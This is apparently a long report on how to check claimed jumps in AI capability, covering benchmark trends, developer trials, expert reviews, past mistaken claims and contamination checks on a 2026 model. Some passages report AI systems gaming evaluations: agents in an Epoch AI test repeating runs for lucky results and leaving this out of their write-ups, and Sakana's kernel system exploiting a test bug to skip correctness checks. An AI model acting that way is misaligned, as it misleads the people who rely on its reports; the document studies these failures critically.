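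The curve also does not show why success declines with task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that a model may have a constant chance of failing per minute of human work. Doubling a task's length would then square the success rate, turning 80% into 64%. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a shallow curve is compatible with a risk of failure that rises, falls or stays constant during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Extending the curve to much longer tasks is therefore risky, even if it fits the existing ones well.

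### When only the finished task counts

Rescoring tests whether models improved gradually even though the pass rate rose suddenly. If they did, evaluators might have predicted the rise from earlier models' error rates, and they can use the same trend to anticipate the next one. This is especially useful for dangerous abilities, because partial credit can give evaluators a warning while the pass rate is still close to zero.

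But many users need the whole task done. Someone who can tell whether a 50-step job was done correctly would need about 13 attempts on average with a model that is 95% reliable per step, but fewer than two with one that is 99% reliable. That is a large change for the user, even if reliability improved steadily. If the user instead checks and corrects every step, the average number of corrections falls from 2.5 to 0.5, which saves much less work.

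Where people can't check the result, completing even 61% of tasks may not be enough. To complete 98% of 50-step tasks, a model would need to get each step right 99.96% of the time. Its usefulness for such work could therefore rise sharply long after its per-step score appears to have levelled off near 100%. A smooth curve on a continuous scale is a good reason to doubt that the model changed suddenly, but it isn't a reason to doubt that the model can now do work its predecessor could not.

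## Checking for effects in real use

A model that finishes more benchmark tasks than its predecessor may still save people little work. Researchers mainly measure practical effects by running randomised trials, asking experts to review what a model delivers, giving models projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, or studying records of how people use models and what they produce.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness | Rough time needed |
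|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI caused people to work faster or better | People may refuse to work without AI | About six months |
| Expert review | Whether professionals would accept the work | The model usually gets no chance to revise | Days to weeks, once the tasks exist |
| Paid freelance projects | Whether a model can complete a whole job to a client's standard | Scores can stay near zero while models improve | Weeks |
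| Usage and outcome records | Whether people rely on a model and what they produce with it | Many other things change at the same time | Months to years |

Most of these studies compare AI with people working alone or follow one company over time. They test a particular jump only if they also include the previous model.

### Trials with software developers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. Any systematic difference in working time should therefore come from the AI and not from the choice of task.

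The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

People's own estimates can therefore be wrong even about whether AI helps. This was one reason METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

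The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, used by people who knew their code very well. Most of the developers had less than 50 hours of practice with Cursor, the main tool in the trial. The one developer with more practice worked faster with AI, but we can't tell from one person's result whether practice or talent made the difference. The AI's code may also have needed a lot of repair. When METR (2025) had an AI agent do some of the trial's tasks alone, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

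METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). Both intervals include no change, so chance could explain either result.

The second trial was harder to run because developers had come to depend on AI. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks from the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

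Missing tasks can hide much of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other 40, an average of 23% if all tasks are equally long. If the developer withholds half of the 40, the average saving on the remaining 80 tasks is about 16%.

Time was also harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long each task had taken. Others were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

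METR considers its raw results a probable lower bound on the true speedup, but only very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much the missing developers and tasks might matter. It puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speedup, which rises to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025.

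METR is considering several changes. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, and giving everyone fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which ones to submit. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also help with the missing tasks, but it would put off more developers and make real effects harder to detect.

To check a jump, researchers could instead assign each task at random to the old model or the new one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so recruitment should be easier. But the trial would need to be large, because the difference between two models is usually smaller than the difference between using a model and using none. If the old model saved 10% of working time and the new one 20%, a trial as small as METR's could easily miss the improvement.

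### Work that experts or clients would accept

Expert reviews are faster, because nobody has to do the work twice. METR (2026) used one to find out how many solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the real projects. The technology news site The Decoder reports that four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

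The maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected ones broke other code or failed to do the main task, which adds to the evidence from the SWE-bench audits that the tests are lenient. Others worked but were badly written.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them fixes by human programmers. If they accept 70% of the human fixes and 35% of the AI ones, for example, the adjusted acceptance rate for AI is 35/70, or 50%. Without this adjustment, the AI rate would be too low, because maintainers also reject some good human work.

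The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and none had the chance to revise its work after feedback, as a human programmer would. METR therefore does not regard the rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit on what the models can do. A few comments from a maintainer might have been enough to fix many of the rejected submissions.

As with lenient tests, these rejections cast doubt on a jump mainly if they are more common for the new model than for the old one. The programming news site daily.dev reports that METR found some signs that acceptable work was increasing more slowly than test scores, but this was one of the study's weaker findings.

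OpenAI's GDPval extends expert review to 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals write tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals then compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 matched or beat the human expert in 38.8% of comparisons. It reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

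These rises need careful interpretation because each preference is a pass-or-fail score. If a model's reports go from slightly worse than a human's to slightly better, its win rate can rise from near zero to near 100%. The model also receives complete instructions at the start, whereas people often have to work out what a client wants. OpenAI created the test and published these scores for its own models, so the evidence would be stronger if an outside group repeated the comparisons.

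The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a much harder test. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design, which took people about 29 hours each on average. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

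That is only six projects, so six more would double the score. The result also predates GPT-5.4 and all of the 2026 models. For systems with such low scores, the index also compares their work directly with that of other systems, which can show progress before any client would accept the work.

The same model can do well on GDPval and poorly on the Remote Labor Index. It could do most of the steps in a freelance project as well as a professional and still fail the project because one file does not open or two drawings do not match. A gain on GDPval without one on the Remote Labor Index suggests that people can use the model for parts of a job but still need to put the parts together and check them.

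### Evidence from AI research

AI companies have unusually detailed records of real use because their own researchers use the newest models every day. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

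OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This alone could change the overall success rate a lot, because success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If a team delegated only the second kind of task and then switched 40% of its delegated tasks to monitoring, its success rate would rise from 25% to about 47% with no improvement in the model.

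OpenAI uses agents for a broad mix of tasks, and the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a notable increase in their use for monitoring between January and August. It also describes researchers delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would lower success rates, although grouping tasks by length partly corrects for that. To separate the model's improvement from the changing mix of tasks, OpenAI could give its March and October agents the same sample of tasks.

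OpenAI's method of judging success adds more uncertainty. For the September figures, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. If unclear outcomes are more common on hard tasks, leaving them out will make the agents look better. Many successes also depended on people. Over the six months before the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November comparison used an updated method and counted only successes without intervention.

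Spending also rose, with the median researcher's daily AI use going from a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 by October. OpenAI attributes the growth to several causes, including more activity and a shift to more expensive models. Some of the higher success rate may therefore come from larger budgets. Researchers were also running a record number of experiments in August, but the company had much more computing power for them than in 2025.

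Measures of how much people value a model are quicker to collect but easier to misread. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers also complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop".

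Anthropic measures the share of its research and development work in which Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the share could change just because Claude rates the work differently.

METR had much better access than most outsiders when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

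This is weaker evidence of practical effects than it might seem, because METR measured improvement with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If contamination or cheating had inflated the benchmark scores, it would also have inflated the apparent acceleration. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

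A model that succeeds on delegated tasks may still be unable to carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

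Fable 5 made no real improvement on the starting method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous count, but its method made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier work. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the extra time and excluding gains from breaking the task's rules.

The models' own write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky result. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing and Sol didn't mention it at all, though their transcripts show that both knew it would inflate their scores. Reviewers had to check the experiments to find that neither model had succeeded, so a company that only counted finished reports would have recorded two successes.

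Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, rebuilt part of the method without mentioning where it came from, and still fell short of the original result. This suggests that both finding an idea and carrying it out were difficult. But the test covers only one human method, and another might be easier to rediscover.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with a similar outcome. Agents spent six days on the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the research in both cases. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, because an agent may be good at a three-hour task that a researcher has chosen and defined, and still be poor at deciding what to try next over several days.

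### Why effects arrive late

People need time to start using a new model and to learn what it does well. Even at OpenAI, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and the agents' total running time did not overtake the researchers' working hours until June. Companies that have to approve new software, train staff and connect the model to their data will usually take longer.

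A large improvement can have little measurable effect during this period. Suppose a new model halves the time programmers need for 30% of their work, so it would save 15% of their time if they all used it. If only a fifth of them use it in the first three months, the average saving is 3%. If those users also spend 10% of their time learning to use it, the average saving falls to 1%. METR's second trial could not have detected an effect of either size, since even its narrower confidence interval spanned 24 percentage points.

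Tasks that AI cannot do can also limit its benefit. OpenAI points out that these tasks take up more of researchers' time as agents take over other research tasks. Checking is often one of them. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Anyone who counts outputs such as proofs or software vulnerability reports in the first week may have to lower the count later.

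Early records can also exaggerate a gain. The first users tend to be enthusiasts who are good with AI and choose the tasks that suit it best. Their results may be real, but other people may not get the same benefit.

Finding no effect in the first few months is weak evidence against a jump. Few people may have used the model, they may still be learning how to use it, or the study may have been too small to detect an effect. The jump may also be real but confined to a skill that wasn't limiting anyone's work. A company can reduce the uncertainty by looking first at people who used the old model every day and switched to the new one in the same software, since they have little to learn.

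If, after several months, people still have to correct the new model's work as often as the old one's, on the same kinds of tasks and with similar budgets, lag is no longer a good explanation for the lack of improvement. A company should choose the measure and the deadline before it sees the results. Otherwise, supporters of the new model can always ask for more time, and sceptics can stop the comparison too soon.

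## Which checks caught past errors, and what they cost

The best-known mistaken claims about AI were usually corrected within days. The corrections also required few resources, mainly because the people making the claims had released the model, the data or the code. One claim in the table, about an enzyme system, is still in dispute. In the last two cases, people underrated a model.

| Claim | Check, and who ran it | Time to correction | Work required | What remained true |
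|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is good at programming problems (2023) | Old and recent contest problems; one engineer | About a day | 20 problems | GPT-4 could solve some new problems |
| GPT-4 gets 100% on MIT questions (2023) | Reading the test data; three students | About a day | Two hours to find the fault, much longer to re-grade | About 58% right in a partial re-grading |
| Reflection 70B scores over 99% on GSM8k (2024) | Re-runs; several outside testers | Five days to an apology, nearly a month to an explanation | Ordinary benchmark runs | Some of its scores |
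| o3 scores 25% on FrontierMath (2024) | Re-run of the released model; Epoch AI | Four months | One run on 290 problems | A score of about 10%, against 2% for earlier models |
| Sakana AI's system speeds up code 10 to 100 times (2025) | Timing and reading the code; users of X | Days | Seconds to hours | Some smaller speedups |
| Llama 4 Maverick ranks second on LMArena (2025) | Ranking the released version; LMArena | Six days | New votes from the site's visitors | A customised version did win the votes |
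| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (2025) | Reply from the keeper of the list | About a day | A few minutes of an expert's time | GPT-5 found solutions the expert had missed |
| Claude agents discovered an enzyme system (2026) | Challenge from a biologist who had studied it | Unresolved | Unknown | The DNA pattern exists, but its function is unknown |
| Reasoning models collapse on long puzzles (2025) | Checking the puzzles and changing the answer format; one critic | Days | A few prompts | Models failed some puzzles that were fair |
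| GPT-5.2 makes little headway on open problems (2025) | A different prompt; two young enthusiasts | Weeks | Spare time | People still had to check the results |

### GPT-4's first exams

One engineer, Horace He, ran the Codeforces test in March 2023. GPT-4 solved all ten old problems and none of the ten recent ones. All 20 were among the easiest on the site. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would fall in the older group would be 1 in 184,756. Twenty problems were enough only because the difference was so large.

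OpenAI's own report had already put GPT-4 in the bottom 5% of Codeforces contestants. The test mattered because it cast doubt on GPT-4's better results on other programming tests. Larger studies later found the same sharp drop, at every level of difficulty, for problems published after September 2021, when most of GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 did not rely entirely on memory. When Microsoft researchers gave it 100 LeetCode problems published after October 2022, it solved more than a third on the first attempt.

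In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test set drawn from MIT courses, which excluded questions with images. Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper on the morning of June 16 and doubted the dataset within two hours. They published their critique the next day, according to Wccftech.

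They found two main faults in the paper. The prompts contained solved example questions, some of them nearly identical to the question GPT-4 had to answer. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, and the paper's researchers tried another prompt whenever it marked one wrong. The paper had 15 authors, including several MIT professors, and it stated that they had reviewed the dataset by hand.

The students then gave GPT-4 the questions without examples. Of the first 96 answers that they and outside experts graded, about 58% were right and 32% wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Repeated attempts alone could make such a score near-perfect, since four independent tries at a 58% success rate would pass 97% of questions.

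A fresh exam can also confirm a gain. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, the economist Bryan Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had been lucky when it did well on one of his old exams. He gave it the exam for a new course with no earlier exams, and it got the highest score in the class. The check took him very little extra work, because he had to write the exam for his students anyway.

### Scores that the released model could not match

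On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of a small AI company, announced Reflection 70B, a modified Llama model that corrected its own errors. According to Air Street Press, its claimed GSM8k score was over 99%. That score was suspicious because more than 1% of GSM8k's official answers were probably wrong, as Hugh Zhang, first author of the GSM1k study, pointed out.

Outside testers could not reproduce the results, and Shumer apologised five days after the announcement, according to IBM. VentureBeat reports that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied training data, published an explanation nearly a month after the announcement. He had found a bug in the original test code that raised several scores, and he could reproduce only some of the results.

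According to The Decoder (2024), Shumer's company used a program called LLM Decontaminator before the launch to look for test questions in the training data. This kind of check cannot find a bug in the test code.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models scored 2%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own results on April 18, 2025, two days after the model's release. Epoch AI's score was about 10%. The correction took four months because outsiders could not test o3 until April.

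The gap is about four standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. A TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana offers several other explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two runs used different versions of the benchmark, one with 180 problems and the other with 290. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version of o3 on its own reasoning puzzles, the released o3 was also a different model, and every version on sale used less computing power than that one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* describes a similar drop when the foundation tested the released model on those puzzles.

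Both FrontierMath scores may therefore be correct. The mistake was to expect the released o3 to match the December result. It still scored about five times as high as earlier models. Epoch AI's test does not show whether OpenAI's access to most of the problems helped, because that access could have raised both scores.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused similar confusion in April 2025, when it entered LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena) in second place. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Simon Willison initially reported this as the released model's rank. He then noticed that Meta had attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement.

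LMArena said this version of Meta's Maverick model was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of its contests so that people could judge for themselves. When it ranked the released version, that version placed 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

An easier check, LMArena's statistical adjustment of its rankings for answer style, had already hinted at the problem. The Decoder notes that it moved the customised version from second place to fifth. The adjustment needed no new votes, but it could not show that the model on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download.

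A jump can hold up even when reported scores are corrected. Fortune (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its Astra model. On one test, the score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% in three hours and was up to 83% the next day, so the size of Astra's lead was uncertain for a day. Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, rose from 98.6% in a draft to 99.99%. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal, and that the ARC Prize Foundation had independently measured 99.9% with an especially powerful setup. That outside result supported Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score.

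### A speedup that was really a slowdown

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites kernels to make them faster. The company claimed that the rewritten kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that users of X found the system did not work as claimed, and that one of them measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pasted one kernel's code into the model o3-mini-high and asked what was wrong with it. He said the model found the bug in 11 seconds.

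Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the test code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, described the system as, in effect, grading its own work.

The episode led Sakana to develop a stricter benchmark, introduced in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). The paper also gives examples of kernels that passed the standard benchmark with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Sakana had published about 30,000 kernels, so other people could keep checking them too. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems and screened it for cheating, moving on to the next fastest if it failed.

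### Solutions that people already had

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he did not know about. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

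This correction took less work than most, but it depended on an expert who knew exactly what the label meant. GPT-5 had still shown a useful ability by finding papers that a specialist had missed.

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake two months later. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had already settled it in a 1977 paper.

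The October correction was right about GPT-5's ten problems, but it did not show that AI was unable to solve open Erdős problems. By January 4, less than three months later, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946.

Novelty is even harder to check when the earlier work is unpublished. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) announced that Claude had found the system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. The system consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene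 editing.

Hunt's CNN report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) adds that the team had studied the enzymes for four years, had known about the repeats for more than a year, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he thinks it more likely that the search drew on more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic suggested.

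Anthropic responds that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team cannot read them. It accepts that other scientists had already identified the enzyme, but claims that the repeats and the partner gene are new discoveries. In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats as it read the DNA. They describe a first phase without human intervention and a later one in which they directed the analysis.

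Mestre and Anthropic could both be right about the main facts. If Mestre's team made the discovery first but nothing from its work reached Claude, the agents made it independently, which would still be evidence of ability. Judging a capability jump depends on whether the earlier work leaked and how much people steered the search.

An auditor could compare Mestre's dated drafts with the full prompts and transcripts, and search the training data for his team's findings. As of mid-October, outsiders could not make that comparison. Even an audit that found no problems would not show that the newest model was necessary. To test that, Anthropic would have to give an older model the same prompt and database.

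### When a test hides ability

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that researchers can make longer without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Many readers concluded that the models could not really reason.

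Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and identified two faults. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution because the boat was too small, but models still scored zero on them. Models also had to list every move, and a 15-disk tower takes 32,767 moves, which could exceed a model's output limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one.

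The reply does not explain all the failures. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, well within the 64,000-token limit. Models were already failing at about that size, and they also failed some river-crossing puzzles that had solutions. The program Lawsen asked for is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. The reply also contained errors, and Lawsen later said he had written it partly as a joke.

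Apple's tests found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but a model with that weakness can still be able to reason. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would produce a list of 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time.

Prompts can hide ability too. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it nobody knew the answer. They got better results when they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each proposed solution, and repeated this until he had one that seemed to work. Someone who presented the same problems as unsolved and asked only once could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability to solve them.

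They also tried many problems and used repeated checks, so their success does not show how much the wording contributed. To measure that, they would have had to run both prompts on the same problems with the same number of attempts. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom was surprised by how many of the early results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from the companies.

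### What each kind of check costs

Re-running an automated test is usually the cheapest check that produces a new score. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Longer tasks cost more. The figures below come from published projects and cover different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

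| Check | Published cost or effort |
|---|---|
| Re-running agents on an existing test | Under $2 a run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard; about $10 in AISI's hacking tests |
| Giving a model open problems | Up to $300 a problem on FrontierMath Erdős, or $20,400 for all 68 |
| Writing new expert questions | About $270 each for GPQA; roughly $300 to $1,000 each for FrontierMath |
| Repairing faulty tasks | 404 hours of engineers' time for SWE-Bench Pro |
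| Studying a company from inside | Two and a half full-time staff for over 11 weeks, for METR's study of Anthropic |
| Randomised trial | Several months, with developers paid $150 an hour in METR's first trial |

Expert time soon costs more than computing. At $60 an hour, the 404 hours of work on SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $24,000. If the 246 tasks in METR's first trial took two hours each on average, the developers' pay came to about $74,000, or $150 an hour. Neither figure includes the researchers' salaries.

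The cost per problem can make open problems look cheaper to solve than they are, because models fail most of them. Quanta Magazine reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. If DeepMind spent $300 on each of the 353, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

Errors can take a long time to correct even when the check is inexpensive. For claims about unreleased models, such as OpenAI's about o3, lack of access can be a bigger obstacle than money.

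### Errors missing from the record

These cases cannot show how often each check works, because the record contains only errors that someone found. Suppose companies publish 100 inflated scores, 50 caused by bugs in public code and 50 by contamination. If outsiders find 40 of the bugs and 5 of the contaminated scores, reading code will look like by far the most useful check, and the record will omit the other 45 contaminated scores.

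The short delays in the table are also weak evidence of how long a typical error lasts, because these cases are unusually famous. More people check claims that spread widely, and an error that produces a hundredfold speedup is easier to notice than one that adds 3 points to a benchmark score. Errors that underrate a model may be even harder to notice, because people have little reason to keep testing a model that seems to have failed.

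To estimate detection rates, researchers could plant known errors in test results and count how many each check finds. To learn how common errors are, they could choose published claims at random and re-run the tests behind all of them, even those nobody doubts. In a similar project published in 2015, psychologists repeated 100 experiments from leading journals. The original papers reported statistically significant results for 97% of the experiments, but only 36% of the repetitions produced significant results.

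## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one jump put through many checks

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model scored far above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier:

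| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55.3 |
| GraphWalks (following links through a very long text) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 41.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 77.8% | 24.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 16.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 13.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.3% | 94.5% | 3.2 |
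| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 83.7% | 86.9% | 3.2 |

Chance cannot explain the larger gains. SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks, so the standard error of the 24-point gap is only about 2.4 points.

The jump looks different when Mythos Preview is compared with models other than Opus 4.6, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on USAMO, so in mathematical proofs Mythos Preview caught up with a rival and did not move far ahead of the field. But on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%, about 20 points behind Mythos Preview.

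### Checks for contamination

Anthropic found signs of memorisation in all three versions of SWE-bench that it checked. On one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original fix, including its helper functions.

To estimate how much memorisation mattered, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the original fix and rate the probability that it was memorised. The rater ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If either method flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score.

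Anthropic repeated this at every possible threshold. At its reference threshold, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so at least 20.9 points of the 24.4-point lead on SWE-bench Pro remained. Mythos Preview kept a large lead at the other thresholds too, although the strictest ones left fewer than 30 tasks and gave noisy results.

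The lead may still have shrunk partly because of memorisation. If the filter removed 15% of SWE-bench Pro and the lead fell by the full 3.5 points, Mythos Preview would have led by about 44 points on the removed tasks, compared with 21 on the rest. Anthropic accepts that its model may have memorised some of the harder tasks.

The filter only catches solutions that resemble the original fix, so it would miss gains from training on similar problems. It also can't correct for broken tasks. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, which is more than the 24-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. But broken tasks could explain the whole gap only if Mythos Preview passed at least 81% of them and Opus 4.6 passed at most 19%.

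Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, the test on scientific charts, in its training data. It rewrote 100 items so that the answer changed, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals.

Memorised answers therefore probably added little to Mythos Preview's score, though the rewritten items may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small advantage from memory. Anthropic did not report this comparison for Opus 4.6, so we can't tell how much of the jump between the two models would remain on the rewritten items.

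Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images. Many of the images were in the training data, and few of the questions were suitable for rewriting. Leaving the test out was reasonable, since nobody could have interpreted the score, but it also removed a result that might not have fitted the pattern.

Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly when Anthropic didn't let it search the web or reason first. Some of its answers were long and contained deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% it got right in short answers a better upper limit on memorisation. Since the gain over Opus 4.6 was only 3.2 points, memorised answers could account for all of it. Mythos Preview also used about a fifth as many tokens per task as Opus 4.6, but remembering answers would shorten its searches too.

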